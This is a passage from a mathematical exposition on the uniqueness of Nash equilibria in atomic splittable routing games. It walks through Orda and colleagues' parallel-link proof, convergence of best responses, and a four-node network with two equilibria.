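Demand limits can keep the flows away from this region. Let the users' demands be d₁ and d₂, with d₁ + d₂ below the capacity of every link. Orda and colleagues then choose ρ₁ = d₂ and ρ₂ = d₁, which is where the weights of 4 and 3 came from. These weights do not depend on C, so they can be the same for every link. Orda and colleagues conclude that the test always succeeds in this case and that the equilibrium is unique in any such two-user network. Shimkin repeats the result in the survey.

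The claim holds if neither demand is more than ten times the other, but it can fail when the demands are very unequal. Suppose C = 10 and the demands are 9.9 and 0.05, which total less than C. On an empty link, the test requires the larger weight to be less than about 13.9 times the smaller. When user 1 sends 9.9 units over the link and user 2 sends none, user 1's weight must be less than about 3% of user 2's. No pair of weights meets both requirements, so the test cannot show whether the equilibrium is unique.

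Equal weights are safer for unequal demands. The test then reduces to

(C − x₁)(C − x₂) > C²/4.

The left side is at least C² − C(x₁ + x₂), so the condition holds whenever the total flow on the link is below three quarters of its capacity. A two-user network with queueing costs therefore has a unique equilibrium if total demand is below three quarters of every link's capacity, however the users divide it.

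These requirements are strong because every link must have enough capacity for all the network's traffic. Orda and colleagues describe the test as useful for lightly loaded networks and interpret its conditions as limiting how steeply costs may rise. Steep polynomial costs can also fail the test, and Harks gives the exact curvature limit for equal weights.

### A failed test does not mean several equilibria

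Diagonal strict convexity is sufficient for uniqueness, but it isn't necessary. Altman and colleagues give an example from bandwidth sharing, the Kelly mechanism, in which each user submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the bandwidth proportional to it. Suppose there are two users and each values its share at exactly the size of the share. User 1's payoff is then

b₁/(b₁ + b₂) − b₁,

and user 2's has the same form. At equilibrium b₂/(b₁ + b₂)² and b₁/(b₁ + b₂)² must both equal 1, so the bids are equal and each is 1/4. There is no other equilibrium.

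Altman and colleagues show that the Jacobian test fails here for every choice of weights. The bids (1, 0) and (2, 0) are enough to show this. User 1 gets all the bandwidth under both, so its marginal payoff stays the same, as does user 2's bid. The weighted sum is therefore zero, but the strict condition requires it to be negative for payoffs.

As a remedy, Altman and colleagues propose comparing shares instead of bids. Let B be the total of the bids and sᵢ = bᵢ/B user i's share. Multiplying user i's marginal payoff by B gives 1 − sᵢ − B. Now take two equilibria, multiply the change in this quantity by the change in the user's share, and add over both users. The B terms cancel because shares add up to 1, leaving −Σᵢ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ)². By the Kuhn-Tucker argument, this sum cannot be negative, so the two equilibria must have the same shares. The first-order conditions then determine B as well.

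Suppose two users with demands of 9 each share two parallel links of capacity 10, both with queueing costs. Either user can put all its traffic on one link while the other user stays off it, so Rosen's condition requires the link test to pass at flows of 9 and 0 and also at 0 and 9. No choice of weights passes the test at both points.

At some flows, the sum of the two blocks passes even though each block fails separately. If the users occupy different links, for example, the blocks with equal weights have rows (20, 19), (1, 2) and (2, 1), (19, 20), and their sum has rows (22, 20), (20, 22). But with flows of 9 and 0.9 on the first link, that link is so close to capacity that its block dominates the sum, which then fails with equal weights. The game still has only one equilibrium, in which each user sends 4.5 units over each link, since Orda and colleagues' proof of uniqueness on parallel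 links does not use diagonal strict convexity.

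## 1993: the uniqueness proof for parallel links

The uniqueness question for parallel links first came up in queueing theory. In *Multi-Agent Customer Allocation in a Stochastic Service System*, Lee and Cohen (1985) studied agents (users, in routing terms) who each direct a stream of customers to several service centres (links) and care about waiting times and the number of customers in service. They proved that an equilibrium exists and gave sufficient conditions for uniqueness. According to Orda and colleagues, Lee and Cohen showed that there is at most one equilibrium in which every user sends some flow through every queue.

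Equilibria of that kind are easy to compare, because all their Kuhn-Tucker conditions are equations. Suppose n users face the same strictly increasing, convex unit costs and all of them use all the links. User i's condition on link l is Tₗ(fₗ) + xᵢₗ·Tₗ′(fₗ) = λᵢ. Adding these conditions over the users gives

n·Tₗ(fₗ) + fₗ·Tₗ′(fₗ) = Λ,

where Λ is the sum of the multipliers. The individual flows have dropped out, and the left side rises strictly with fₗ. If Λ were higher in one such equilibrium than in another, every link would carry more traffic, which is impossible with a fixed total demand. So Λ is the same in both, and so is every link total. User i's flow on a link is then (λᵢ − Tₗ)/Tₗ′, and only one λᵢ makes these flows add up to dᵢ.

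Lee and Cohen used their result to settle the case of identical queues, where every user uses every queue at equilibrium. If one queue carried more traffic than another, some user would have more flow on the busier one. That user would have a higher marginal cost there and would shift traffic away. The queues therefore carry equal total traffic, and the same reasoning shows that each user splits its demand evenly.

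When the links differ, a user may do best to avoid some of them. The user's condition on an unused link is only an inequality, so the sum above is no longer an equation. Two users on two links have nine patterns of use, since each can use one link, the other or both. Lee and Cohen's theorem compares equilibria within only one of these patterns and doesn't settle whether the others also contain equilibria. Orda and colleagues cite one other result, by Economides and Silvester in 1991. It covers only two servers and two users, where one user minimises average delay and the other minimises the probability of being blocked, so the general question was still open.

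### The theorem

Orda and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every pattern of use at once. User i's cost on link l may depend only on the user's own flow there, xᵢₗ, and the link's total flow, fₗ. The main assumption is that the user's marginal cost, mᵢₗ(xᵢₗ, fₗ), strictly increases in each argument wherever the cost is finite. A game on parallel links then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which uniquely determines every user's flow on every link.

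The function mᵢₗ has the index i because costs may differ between users. Shimkin mentions user-dependent prices as one reason. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of users, the load on the links or the steepness of the costs, all of which can make Rosen's test fail.

A cost equal to a user's own flow times T(f), where f is the link's total flow and T is strictly increasing and convex, meets the main assumption. For marginal cost to increase strictly in own flow with total flow held fixed, T′(f) must be positive whenever f is. Harks explains that if T′ were zero at some positive flow, convexity would make it zero at all smaller flows, so T would be constant there instead of strictly increasing. T′(0) can be zero because the only possible own flow on an empty link is zero.

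### The proof in five steps

1. Take two equilibria and call them "old" and "new". The old one has flows xᵢₗ, totals fₗ and multipliers λᵢ, and the new one has x′ᵢₗ, f′ₗ and λ′ᵢ. For every user and every link, the Kuhn-Tucker conditions are

   mᵢₗ(xᵢₗ, fₗ) ≥ λᵢ, with equality if xᵢₗ > 0,

   mᵢₗ(x′ᵢₗ, f′ₗ) ≥ λ′ᵢ, with equality if x′ᵢₗ > 0.

2. Compare one user on one link. The claim is that if λ′ᵢ ≤ λᵢ and f′ₗ ≥ fₗ, then x′ᵢₗ ≤ xᵢₗ. This is obvious if x′ᵢₗ = 0. Otherwise the new condition is an equality, and

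   mᵢₗ(x′ᵢₗ, f′ₗ) = λ′ᵢ ≤ λᵢ ≤ mᵢₗ(xᵢₗ, fₗ) ≤ mᵢₗ(xᵢₗ, f′ₗ).

The last inequality holds because marginal cost rises with the link total. The two ends of the chain have the same total f′ₗ and differ only in own flow. Since marginal cost strictly increases in own flow, x′ᵢₗ cannot exceed xᵢₗ. Swapping the primed and unprimed quantities shows that if λ′ᵢ ≥ λᵢ and f′ₗ ≤ fₗ, then x′ᵢₗ ≥ xᵢₗ.

3. Suppose some totals rose, and let R be the set of links with f′ₗ > fₗ.

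   A user whose multiplier did not rise sends no more than before over each link in R, by step 2.

Now take a user whose multiplier rose. The total flow on each link outside R did not rise, so by the mirror statement the user sends at least as much as before over each of those links. Since the user's demand is fixed, it sends no more than before over the links in R combined.

So no user has increased its combined flow over R. But the total on every link in R rose, which is a contradiction. R is therefore empty, and no total rose. Since the totals add up to the same demand in both equilibria, none fell either, and f′ₗ = fₗ on every link.

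4. Suppose user i's multiplier fell, so that λ′ᵢ < λᵢ. On every link with x′ᵢₗ > 0,

   mᵢₗ(x′ᵢₗ, fₗ) = λ′ᵢ < λᵢ ≤ mᵢₗ(xᵢₗ, fₗ),

   and therefore x′ᵢₗ < xᵢₗ. On the remaining links x′ᵢₗ is zero, so it cannot exceed xᵢₗ. The user has flow on at least one link, so its new flows add up to less than its old ones. But both must add up to dᵢ. Exchanging old and new rules out a rise in the same way, so λ′ᵢ = λᵢ for every user.

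5. Totals and multipliers now agree, so both statements in step 2 apply to every user on every link. One gives x′ᵢₗ ≤ xᵢₗ and the other gives x′ᵢₗ ≥ xᵢₗ. The two equilibria are the same.

The multiplier is the marginal cost at which a user stops adding flow to a link. This makes step 2 intuitive, because a user whose multiplier has not risen will not send more flow over a link that has become busier.

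The printed proof has a small slip at the end of step 2, where it uses only the fact that marginal cost is nondecreasing in a player's own flow. This is too weak, because marginal cost could then be the same at a larger flow. The theorem assumes that marginal cost strictly increases, so the result is unaffected.

### What each assumption is for

The uniqueness argument uses the fact that every equilibrium satisfies the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, but not the converse, that every flow satisfying them is an equilibrium. The converse holds because each user's cost is convex, and the existence of an equilibrium also depends on this convexity.

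Step 2 requires that a user's marginal cost depend on other users only through the link total. If user 1's cost rose more with user 2's traffic than with user 3's, the same own flow and the same total could give user 1 different marginal costs in the two equilibria, and the chain of inequalities would fail. No step compares one user's marginal cost with another's, so costs can be user-specific and the proof needs no common weights of the kind Rosen's condition uses.

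Step 3 relies on the links being parallel. A user who sends less over the links outside R must send more over R, and the same multiplier applies to all its links. In networks with more nodes, a user has a multiplier at every node, so the users can no longer be divided up this way.

Orda and colleagues also assume that each user's cost increases with its own flow and with the total flow. Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, point out that their own uniqueness proof uses the assumption about own flow only to stop users from sending traffic around cycles. Parallel links have no cycles, so this assumption is unnecessary there. A link's cost could even be negative, provided its users' marginal costs still rise.

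The two monotonicity assumptions do different work, and weakening them has different effects.

The proof holds unchanged if marginal cost never falls as the link total rises but may stay the same, because step 2 only needs the last inequality in its chain to hold weakly. Richman and Shimkin note that this allows for isolated or high-priority users, whose costs do not depend on anyone else's traffic, though these users may slow others down.

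Step 2 fails if marginal cost can fall as the total flow rises. With the concave T(f) = f/(1 + f), a user alone on the link with 4 units has marginal cost 0.96. If other users add 1 unit and this user adds half a unit, the total rises to 5.5, but the user's marginal cost falls to about 0.953. So a user can send more over a busier link without a higher marginal cost. This alone doesn't produce a second equilibrium, but the proof no longer rules one out.

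Suppose marginal cost strictly increases in the link total but only weakly in own flow. Step 2 still works if at least one of its two assumed inequalities is strict. This always holds in Step 3, since totals strictly rise on R and the users compared outside R have strictly higher multipliers. Step 4 also needs only the weak version, but Step 5 fails. Richman and Shimkin prove the corresponding result for a somewhat larger class of networks: link totals and marginal costs are unique, and so are the flows of any user whose marginal cost strictly increases in own flow. Other users may be able to swap places, as the cars and vans could among infinitesimal users, whose marginal cost T(f) does not depend on own flow.

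With only weak monotonicity in both arguments, even the total flow on each link can differ between equilibria. This happens, for example, with two links that each have a constant unit cost of 1.

### A shorter argument from 2026

In November 2026, Harks proved uniqueness for a much wider family of games, in which each user's cost has the form of its own flow times T, where T may be user-specific. On parallel links, the argument reduces to comparing two links.

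Suppose again that the totals rose on a set of links R. Then some user sends more over R than before. It must send more over some link s in R and less over some link t outside R. On s, both its own flow and the total have risen, so its marginal cost is higher. On t, its own flow has fallen and the total has not risen, so its marginal cost is lower. With m for the user's old marginal costs and m′ for its new ones,

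m′ₛ ≤ m′ₜ < mₜ ≤ mₛ < m′ₛ.

The first inequality holds because the user has flow on s in the new equilibrium, and the third because it had flow on t in the old one. The chain implies m′ₛ < m′ₛ, which is a contradiction, so the total flow on each link must be the same in both equilibria. If a user's own flows still differed, that user would send more over one link and less over another while the totals stayed the same, and the chain would again give a contradiction.

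This argument does not need to sort users by their multipliers. It also shows where marginal cost must increase strictly in a user's own flow. If the increase is only weak, the middle inequality in the chain becomes weak, but the last one stays strict because the total flow on s has risen. The total flows therefore still agree, and only the comparison of individual flows fails.

### Two users in the running example

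In the running example, T₁(f) = 1 + f, T₂(f) = 6 + f, and total demand is 5. Let user 1 have a demand of 1 and user 2 a demand of 4.

Suppose both users use both links, with user 1 sending x over the first link and user 2 sending y. Equal marginal costs require 4x + 2y = 11 for user 1 and x + 2y = 7 for user 2. The solution has x = 4/3, which is more than user 1's total demand, so there is no equilibrium of the kind that Lee and Cohen's theorem covers.

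If user 1 sends all its flow over the first link, then x = 1 and user 2's equation gives y = 3. User 2 sends its remaining unit over the second link, so the total flow is 4 on the first link and 1 on the second.

| | Flow on first link | Marginal cost there | Flow on second link | Marginal cost there | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | 0 | 6 + 1 + 0 = 7 | 6 |
| User 2 | 3 | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 8 |

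User 2 has equal marginal costs on its two links. User 1 has a marginal cost of 7 on the link it does not use, which is above its multiplier of 6, so it has no reason to move flow there. All the Kuhn-Tucker conditions hold, and by Theorem 1 there is no need to try the other patterns.

Infinitesimal users would put all 5 units on the first link, at a unit cost of 6. Here the links carry 4 and 1 units, at unit costs of 5 and 7. User 2 sends 1 unit over the second link, despite its higher unit cost, because this lowers the cost of its other 3 units on the first. Moving a little of that flow back would save 2 per unit moved, the difference in unit costs. But it would also raise the cost of user 2's 3 units on the first link and lower that of its 1 unit on the second, which adds a net 2 per unit moved and cancels the saving. User 1 benefits from the lower cost on the first link without diverting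 any flow. Its average cost is 5 per unit, against 5.5 for user 2.

The example also shows why the link totals determine each user's flows at equilibrium. If the users exchange half a unit, user 1 sends 0.5 over each link and user 2 sends 3.5 over the first and 0.5 over the second. The totals are still 4 and 1, but user 1's marginal costs are now 5.5 and 7.5, and user 2's are 8.5 and 7.5. User 1 would therefore move flow to the first link, and user 2 to the second. If the users were infinitesimal, it would not matter which of them used which link, as long as the totals stayed the same.

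The amount of traffic on the second link depends on how demand is divided among users. If two users have equal demands, the link carries 5/6 of a unit. It carries the same amount when their demands are somewhat unequal because, by the summed condition from the beginning of the section, the link totals depend on the number of users and not on how demand is split between them, as long as both users use both links. This holds until the larger demand reaches 10/3. After that, the smaller user sends nothing over the second link and the larger user sends a quarter of its demand over it, which is 1 unit for a demand of 4 and 1.25 units when a single user has all 5.

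### Larger users use more of every link

Orda and colleagues prove that when all users have the same cost functions, a user with a larger demand sends at least as much over every link at equilibrium as a user with a smaller demand, and strictly more over every link that the user with the larger demand uses. In the example, user 2 sends 3 over the first link and 1 over the second, while user 1 sends 1 over the first and nothing over the second.

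The proof is another chain of inequalities, this time between two users in one equilibrium. Suppose user i sends more than user j over link s, and let t be any link that user j uses. With common costs the marginal-cost functions need no user index, and

mₜ(xⱼₜ, fₜ) = λⱼ ≤ mₛ(xⱼₛ, fₛ) < mₛ(xᵢₛ, fₛ) = λᵢ ≤ mₜ(xᵢₜ, fₜ).

Both ends of the chain have the same total flow on t, so user i also sends more over t. Therefore, a user who sends more than another over one link sends more over every link, except those where both send nothing. The user with the larger demand must send more over at least one link, so it never sends less over any link. By the same chain, it also has the higher multiplier, as in the example, where the multipliers are 8 and 6.

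It follows that users with equal demands have identical flows, and that the sets of links that users choose are nested. Every larger user also sends flow over the smallest user's links, while some links may carry only the largest users' traffic.

The ordering requires all users to have the same link costs, but uniqueness does not. Suppose user 1 pays a toll of 5 per unit on the first link and user 2 pays none. User 1 then sends its whole unit over the second link, and user 2 sends 3.5 units over the first link and 0.5 over the second. This is still the only equilibrium, but the smaller user now has twice as much flow on the second link as the larger one.

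Users can also disagree about which link is better, even when they all face the same cost functions. They agree if the link with the lower unit cost at equilibrium always has the lower slope T′ too, because a user with flow on the higher-cost link then needs more flow on the lower-cost link to equalize the marginal costs. Queueing costs have this property, since the slope of 1/(C − f) is the square of the unit cost. Every user therefore sends at least as much flow over a higher-capacity link as over a lower-capacity one. Blocq and Orda (2016), in *How Good is Bargained Routing?*, prove the same connection between unit cost and slope whenever every link's unit cost is the same function of its spare capacity and is convex and strictly increasing in the flow.

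Orda and colleagues give an example where the agreement breaks down. The unit cost is f + 1/(C − f), the link capacities are 201 and 100, and the users' demands are 9.53 and 290. At equilibrium the small user sends everything over the second link, while the large user sends about 200 units over the first and 90 over the second. The unit costs are roughly 201 on the first link and 102 on the second, but the slopes are about 2 and 5.5. The small user cares mostly about the unit cost, whereas the slope matters more to the large user because it applies to much more of its own traffic.

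### Do users find the equilibrium?

Uniqueness does not show how users would reach the equilibrium. Orda and colleagues prove convergence in one case, where two users share two links and take turns switching to their best response to the other's current flow. The flows then converge to the equilibrium from any feasible starting point.

The proof uses the fact that when user 1 puts more flow on a link, user 2's best response is to put the same amount or less there than before. Suppose user 1 has more flow on the first link after its second move than after its first. User 2 then keeps its flow there the same or reduces it, user 1 responds by keeping its flow the same or increasing it, and so on. Each user's flow on the link therefore moves in only one direction. Since the flows are bounded, they converge, and by continuity the limit is a pair of mutual best responses.

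Suppose each user in the running example has a demand of 2.5. When one user sends y over the first link, the other's best response is to send 3.125 − y/2 there, or its whole demand if that is smaller. If user 2 starts with everything on the first link, user 1 sends 1.875 over it, user 2 changes to about 2.19, user 1 to 2.03 and user 2 to 2.11. Each move halves the distance to the equilibrium value of about 2.083.

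Mertzios's *Fast Convergence of Routing Games with Splittable Flows* extended the result to two users on any number of parallel links, and to networks built from links in series and in parallel. From the third move onwards, each user reallocates at most a fixed fraction of the flow that the other user just reallocated, so the number of moves needed to bring the reallocated flow below ε grows only like log(1/ε). For affine costs the fraction is one half, as in the example. In general it depends on the lowest slope of the unit costs, and the bound gives no rate if that slope can be zero, as it is for T(f) = f² on an empty link.

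Less is known about convergence with more than two users. Altman et al. (2001), in *Routing into two parallel links*, studied several adjustment schemes for any number of users on two links with linear costs, and analysed convergence from starting points near the equilibrium. *On the convergence of the best-response algorithm in routing games* proves that best responses taken in sequence converge for any number of users and links if unit costs are linear, and for two users under a wide class of costs. The proof shows that repeated best responses, in whatever order the users move, eventually shrink any small difference between two flows. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, convergence for many users with general convex costs.

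If users update simultaneously instead of taking turns, their flows may never converge. In the running example, suppose three users each control 5/3 of the 5 units and all update at the same time. If all the traffic starts on the first link, each user's best response is to keep 1.25 units there. Against those flows, each user's best response is to put its whole 5/3 back on the first link. The users alternate between these two flows forever and never reach the unique equilibrium, which lies between them, with about 1.46 units from each user on the first link.

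Small continuous adjustments are safer than simultaneous jumps. In July 2026 Harks analysed a process in which every user steadily moves its flow towards the split that would be cheapest at the current marginal costs, with a quadratic penalty that favours even splits. Because of the penalty, the process's resting points need not be Nash equilibria of the original game. On parallel links, any resting point where every user uses every link is locally stable, and flows that start close enough approach it exponentially fast. This holds for any number of users and any non-decreasing T for which f·T(f) is convex. The result does not cover the example with demands of 1 and 4 when the penalty is small, because user 1 still leaves the second link unused.

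## 1993: what the proof achieves in general networks

In a larger network, a route can use several links and share some of them with other routes. The parallel-link proof does not apply to such networks, which Orda and colleagues took up in the second half of their 1993 paper. Besides giving the test based on Rosen's condition, they proved uniqueness in two other cases and found a four-node network with two equilibria.

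### A multiplier at every node

On parallel links, a user's multiplier λᵢ is the marginal cost of getting from the source to the destination. In a general network, user i has a multiplier λᵢ(v) at every node v, the least marginal cost of getting a little extra flow from its source to v. For every link l from a node u to a node v, the Kuhn-Tucker conditions are

- if xᵢₗ > 0, the marginal cost on l equals λᵢ(v) − λᵢ(u);
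- if xᵢₗ = 0, the marginal cost on l is at least λᵢ(v) − λᵢ(u).

User i can reach v by taking the route to u with the lowest marginal cost and then link l, so λᵢ(v) is at most λᵢ(u) plus the user's marginal cost on l. If λᵢ(v) is strictly less than this sum, the user sends no flow on l. Adding these conditions along a route cancels the multipliers of the intermediate nodes. All routes on which the user has flow on every link therefore have the same marginal cost, and no other route has a lower one. Richman and Shimkin measure the multipliers from each node to the destination instead, which only reverses their signs.

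In an example from the paper's appendix, two users send 7 and 4 units from node 1 to node 4. Both face the same unit costs, and a queueing cost plus a constant can produce the values for each link.

| Link | Unit cost | Slope | User 1's flow | User 1's marginal cost | User 2's flow | User 2's marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 24 | 3 | 19 |
| 1→3 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 26 | 1 | 22 |
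| 2→3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2→4 | 21 | 2 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 23 |
| 3→4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 25 | 3 | 20 |

User 1's multipliers at nodes 1 to 4 are 0, 24, 26 and 51, and user 2's are 0, 19, 22 and 42. Each marginal cost in the table is the difference between the multipliers at the two ends of its link, so this is an equilibrium.

It also breaks the rule, which holds on parallel links, that a user with a larger demand never sends less over any link than a user with a smaller one. User 1 has the larger demand but sends 1 unit over the link 2→3, while user 2 sends 2. The only route through that link also uses 1→2 and 3→4, the two links with the steepest costs. Steepness matters more to the user with more flow, so user 1 prefers the other routes.

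### Where the parallel-link proof breaks

The comparison of one user on one link still holds in general networks. If λᵢ(v) − λᵢ(u) is no higher in the second equilibrium than in the first, and the total flow on the link is no lower, then user i's flow on the link is no higher. The proof runs into difficulty when it has to combine these comparisons.

In a network, the difference λᵢ(v) − λᵢ(u) can rise on one link and fall on another for the same user, so users can no longer be sorted by whether their multiplier rose.

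The proof also relies on each user's link flows adding up to its demand. In a network, a user can move flow from a route with one link to a route with three, which increases the sum of its link flows without changing its demand. The demand instead fixes the difference between inflow and outflow at each node. The change in a user's flows from one equilibrium to another therefore has no net inflow at any node, which makes it a *circulation*. This restricts the changes much less than a fixed sum does. In the counterexample below, the total flow rises on five of the six links from one equilibrium to the other.

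A user's flow on a link can rise while the link's total flow falls, or fall while the total rises. The two changes then have opposite effects on the user's marginal cost, and monotonicity alone does not determine which effect is larger. This can also happen on parallel links, but because demand is fixed there, some user always has a pair of links on which its own flow changes do not oppose the changes in the totals. In a general network, the counterpart of this pair is a cycle of links with the same property, and such a cycle may not exist.

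### Identical users

Orda and colleagues prove uniqueness in every network for users with the same source, destination, demand and cost functions. These users' own changes cannot conflict in this way with the changes in the totals. The proof first compares two users in one equilibrium and then one user in two equilibria.

Suppose identical users i and j have different flows in some equilibrium. Subtracting j's flows from i's gives a circulation, because their demands are equal. We draw an arrow along every link where i sends more than j, and against the direction of every link where i sends less. Since the circulation has no net inflow at any node, every node that an arrow enters also has an arrow leaving it. The network is finite, so following the arrows must eventually lead back to a node visited before, which completes a cycle.

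Now let D(v) = λᵢ(v) − λⱼ(v). Take an arrow along a link l from u to v. User i has flow on the link, so its condition is an equality, while user j's may be an inequality. Subtracting one from the other gives

D(v) − D(u) ≥ mₗ(xᵢₗ, fₗ) − mₗ(xⱼₗ, fₗ) > 0,

where the last step holds because marginal cost strictly increases in own flow and both users face the same total. If the arrow runs against the link, from v to u, exchanging the users gives D(u) > D(v). Either way, D is higher at the head of the arrow than at its tail. It would therefore rise at every step around the cycle and still have to return to its starting value, which is impossible. All n users must have the same flows, and each sends fₗ/n over link l.

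Now suppose there are two equilibria, an old one and a new one. Subtract one user's old flows from its new ones, draw the arrows as before, and let D(v) be the user's new multiplier at v minus its old one. The link total is always n times the user's flow, so wherever the user sends more than before, the total has also risen. Both increases raise the marginal cost, so D rises along the arrow. Wherever the user sends less, both decreases lower the marginal cost, and D again rises along the arrow. D would therefore have to rise all the way around a cycle, which is the same contradiction as before, so the two equilibria must coincide.

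This proof requires less of the link cost T than the proof for parallel links. The parallel-link proof needs T to be convex so that a user's marginal cost rises when only other users add traffic. This proof doesn't need that property, because it compares users with the link's total flow held fixed, and compares equilibria by changing a user's own flow and the total in proportion. It therefore works for the concave cost T(f) = f/(1 + f), where the parallel-link proof fails, because a user's marginal cost rises with its own flow when the total is fixed, and T(f) + f·T′(f)/n rises with f.

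Cominetti and colleagues reached identical users by another path, by showing that a potential function characterises their equilibrium in any network. If costs are own flow times T, the function follows directly from the equal split. Each user's marginal cost on a link is then T(f) + f·T′(f)/n, which is the derivative of

(1/n)·f·T(f) + (1 − 1/n)·∫₀^f T(z) dz.

Summed over links, this is a weighted average of the users' combined cost and Beckmann's objective. With one user, only the combined cost remains, and as the number of users grows, the weight shifts to Beckmann's objective. Identical users therefore have a common objective, which finite-size users generally lack, and convex optimisation can find their equilibrium to any accuracy. Computing it exactly may not be possible, because equilibrium flows in these games can be irrational, as *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing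 Games with Convex Cost Functions* (2018) points out.

### Users who all use the same links

Orda and colleagues also prove a uniqueness result that allows unequal demands but covers only some equilibria. All users share a source and destination and face the same strictly increasing, convex unit costs. For each set of links L, there is at most one equilibrium in which every user sends flow over every link in L and nobody uses any other link. This extends Lee and Cohen's theorem from parallel queues to networks.

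As on parallel links, adding the n users' conditions on each link in L eliminates the individual flows:

fₗ·Tₗ′(fₗ) + n·Tₗ(fₗ) = Λ(v) − Λ(u),

where Λ(v) is the sum of the users' multipliers at v. Call the left side Sₗ(fₗ), which again rises strictly with fₗ.

If there is another equilibrium on the same links, with totals f′ₗ and summed multipliers Λ′, let E(v) = Λ′(v) − Λ(v). Subtract the two equations for each link, multiply by the change in its total, and add over links:

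Σₗ (Sₗ(f′ₗ) − Sₗ(fₗ))·(f′ₗ − fₗ) = Σₗ (E(v) − E(u))·(f′ₗ − fₗ).

On the right, each E(v) is multiplied by the net change in inflow at v, which is zero because the difference between the two sets of totals is a circulation. On the left, every link whose total has changed contributes a positive term. So no total has changed.

Orda and colleagues refer back to the parallel-link proof for the individual flows. With a multiplier at every node, the cycle argument is more direct. If a user's flows differed between two equilibria with the same link totals, its marginal cost would be higher on links where it sent more and lower on links where it sent less. D would then rise at every step around a cycle, which is impossible. This step works in any network, whichever links are in use, so two different equilibria must differ in their link totals.

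In the example with demands of 7 and 4, the values of Sₗ are 43 on 1→2, 48 on 1→3, 5 on 2→3, 50 on 2→4 and 45 on 3→4. They add up to 93 along each of the three routes. This calculation doesn't depend on how the 11 units are divided, so two users with 5.5 units each would produce the same totals.

Orda and colleagues state the theorem separately for each set L, which leaves open whether two different sets could each have an equilibrium. A small extension of the proof rules this out. On a link that nobody uses, adding the users' inequalities gives n·Tₗ(0) ≥ Λ(v) − Λ(u). When these links are included, the left side of the equation above is at most the right side, which is still zero, so the totals agree again.

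The extension does not help when some users send flow over a link that others avoid. The link then has a positive total, but adding equalities for some users and inequalities for others gives only

Sₗ(fₗ) ≥ Λ(v) − Λ(u).

If the link carries less traffic in the other equilibrium, this inequality has the wrong direction for the proof, and the left side of the sum can be positive. The theorem therefore does not rule out a second equilibrium in which some users avoid links that others use, as happens in the running example with demands of 1 and 4.

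When users share unit costs and endpoints, the equilibrium is usually unique if their demands are nearly equal. As the demands approach equality, every equilibrium approaches the unique equilibrium of identical users, because a limit of equilibria is itself an equilibrium. Suppose every link unused in the identical-user equilibrium has a marginal cost strictly above the difference between its end multipliers. Then, for demands close enough to equal, all users use the same links in every equilibrium, and there is only one equilibrium.

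### The four-node counterexample

The counterexample adds a direct link 1→4 to the five links of the earlier example. Two users each send 40 units from node 1 to node 4. The table gives the link totals and user 1's flows and marginal costs in the two equilibria, A and B.

| Link | User 1's flow in A | Total in A | User 1's marginal cost in A | User 1's flow in B | Total in B | User 1's marginal cost in B |
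|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 22 | 40 | 102 | 20 | 43 | 100 |
| 1→3 | 10 | 22 | 109 | 18 | 23 | 110 |
| 1→4 | 8 | 18 | 201 | 2 | 14 | 200 |
| 2→3 | 14 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 10 |
| 2→4 | 8 | 24 | 99 | 16 | 26 | 100 |
| 3→4 | 24 | 38 | 92 | 22 | 40 | 90 |

User 1 uses every link in both equilibria, so its marginal cost must be the same on all four routes. In A, this cost is 201 on the direct link, 102 + 99 through node 2, 109 + 92 through node 3, and 102 + 7 + 92 through both nodes. In B, it is 200 on every route. User 2's flows are the total flows minus user 1's. Its marginal cost on every route is 120 in A and 150 in B.

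The example escapes the cycle argument on the link 2→3. From A to B, user 1's multipliers change by 0, −2, +1 and −1 at nodes 1 to 4. One cycle in user 1's flow changes visits nodes 2, 4, 1 and 3 and returns to node 2. The multiplier changes along it are −2, −1, 0 and +1, so they rise for three steps, as they would for identical users. The final step, from node 3 to node 2, runs against the link 2→3, where user 1 has cut its flow from 14 to 4. For identical users this cut would lower the marginal cost. Here the marginal cost rises from 7 to 10, because user 2 has added 11 units and raised the total from 16 to 17. The change in the multiplier can therefore drop from +1 back to −2 without contradiction.

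### Fitting costs to the two equilibria

Orda and colleagues started from the flows and marginal costs and then constructed functions to match them. For each user and link, the marginal-cost function only has to take two given values, one in each equilibrium, and strictly increase in both the user's own flow and the total flow on the link. Such a function exists if the equilibrium with the higher marginal cost also has a higher user flow, a higher total flow, or both. All twelve pairs of values in the example meet this condition.

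The functions combine a power of own flow x with a power of the total f. If own flow is higher where the marginal cost is higher, the form is

a·xᵖ + b·f^(1/p),

with a and b positive. Otherwise the total must be higher there, and the exponents change places. A large enough p makes one term grow as steeply as necessary while the other hardly changes, so positive a and b can always match both values. For user 1 on the link 1→2, p = 1 is enough, and the marginal cost is about 2.64x + 1.10f. On 2→3 the marginal cost has to rise by more than 40% while the total rises by about 6%, and the smallest whole number that works is p = 6. Integrating the marginal cost over the user's own flow, with the other user's flow fixed, gives the cost function itself.

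These costs satisfy all the assumptions of the parallel-link theorem, so the example proves that the theorem fails in general networks. However, Shimkin notes that Orda and colleagues did not give the costs as own flow times a unit cost, and no convex unit cost could produce them, even one that applied only to user 1. Suppose user 1's unit cost T on the link 1→2 had slope s at the total flow of 40 in A. User 1's flow there is 22, so its marginal cost would be T(40) + 22s = 102. In B the total is 43 and user 1's flow is 20. By convexity, the unit cost would be at least T(40) + 3s and its slope at least s, so the marginal cost would be at least T(40) + 23s, which is more than 102, while the example requires 100.

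The two users also need different cost functions. On 1→2 in B, user 1 sends 20 units at a marginal cost of 100, while user 2 sends 23 units at a marginal cost of 30. If they shared a marginal cost function that increases in a user's own flow, user 2's marginal cost would be higher. No common cost functions would work with these demands. Both users send 40 units between the same nodes, so common costs would make them identical, and identical users have only one equilibrium.

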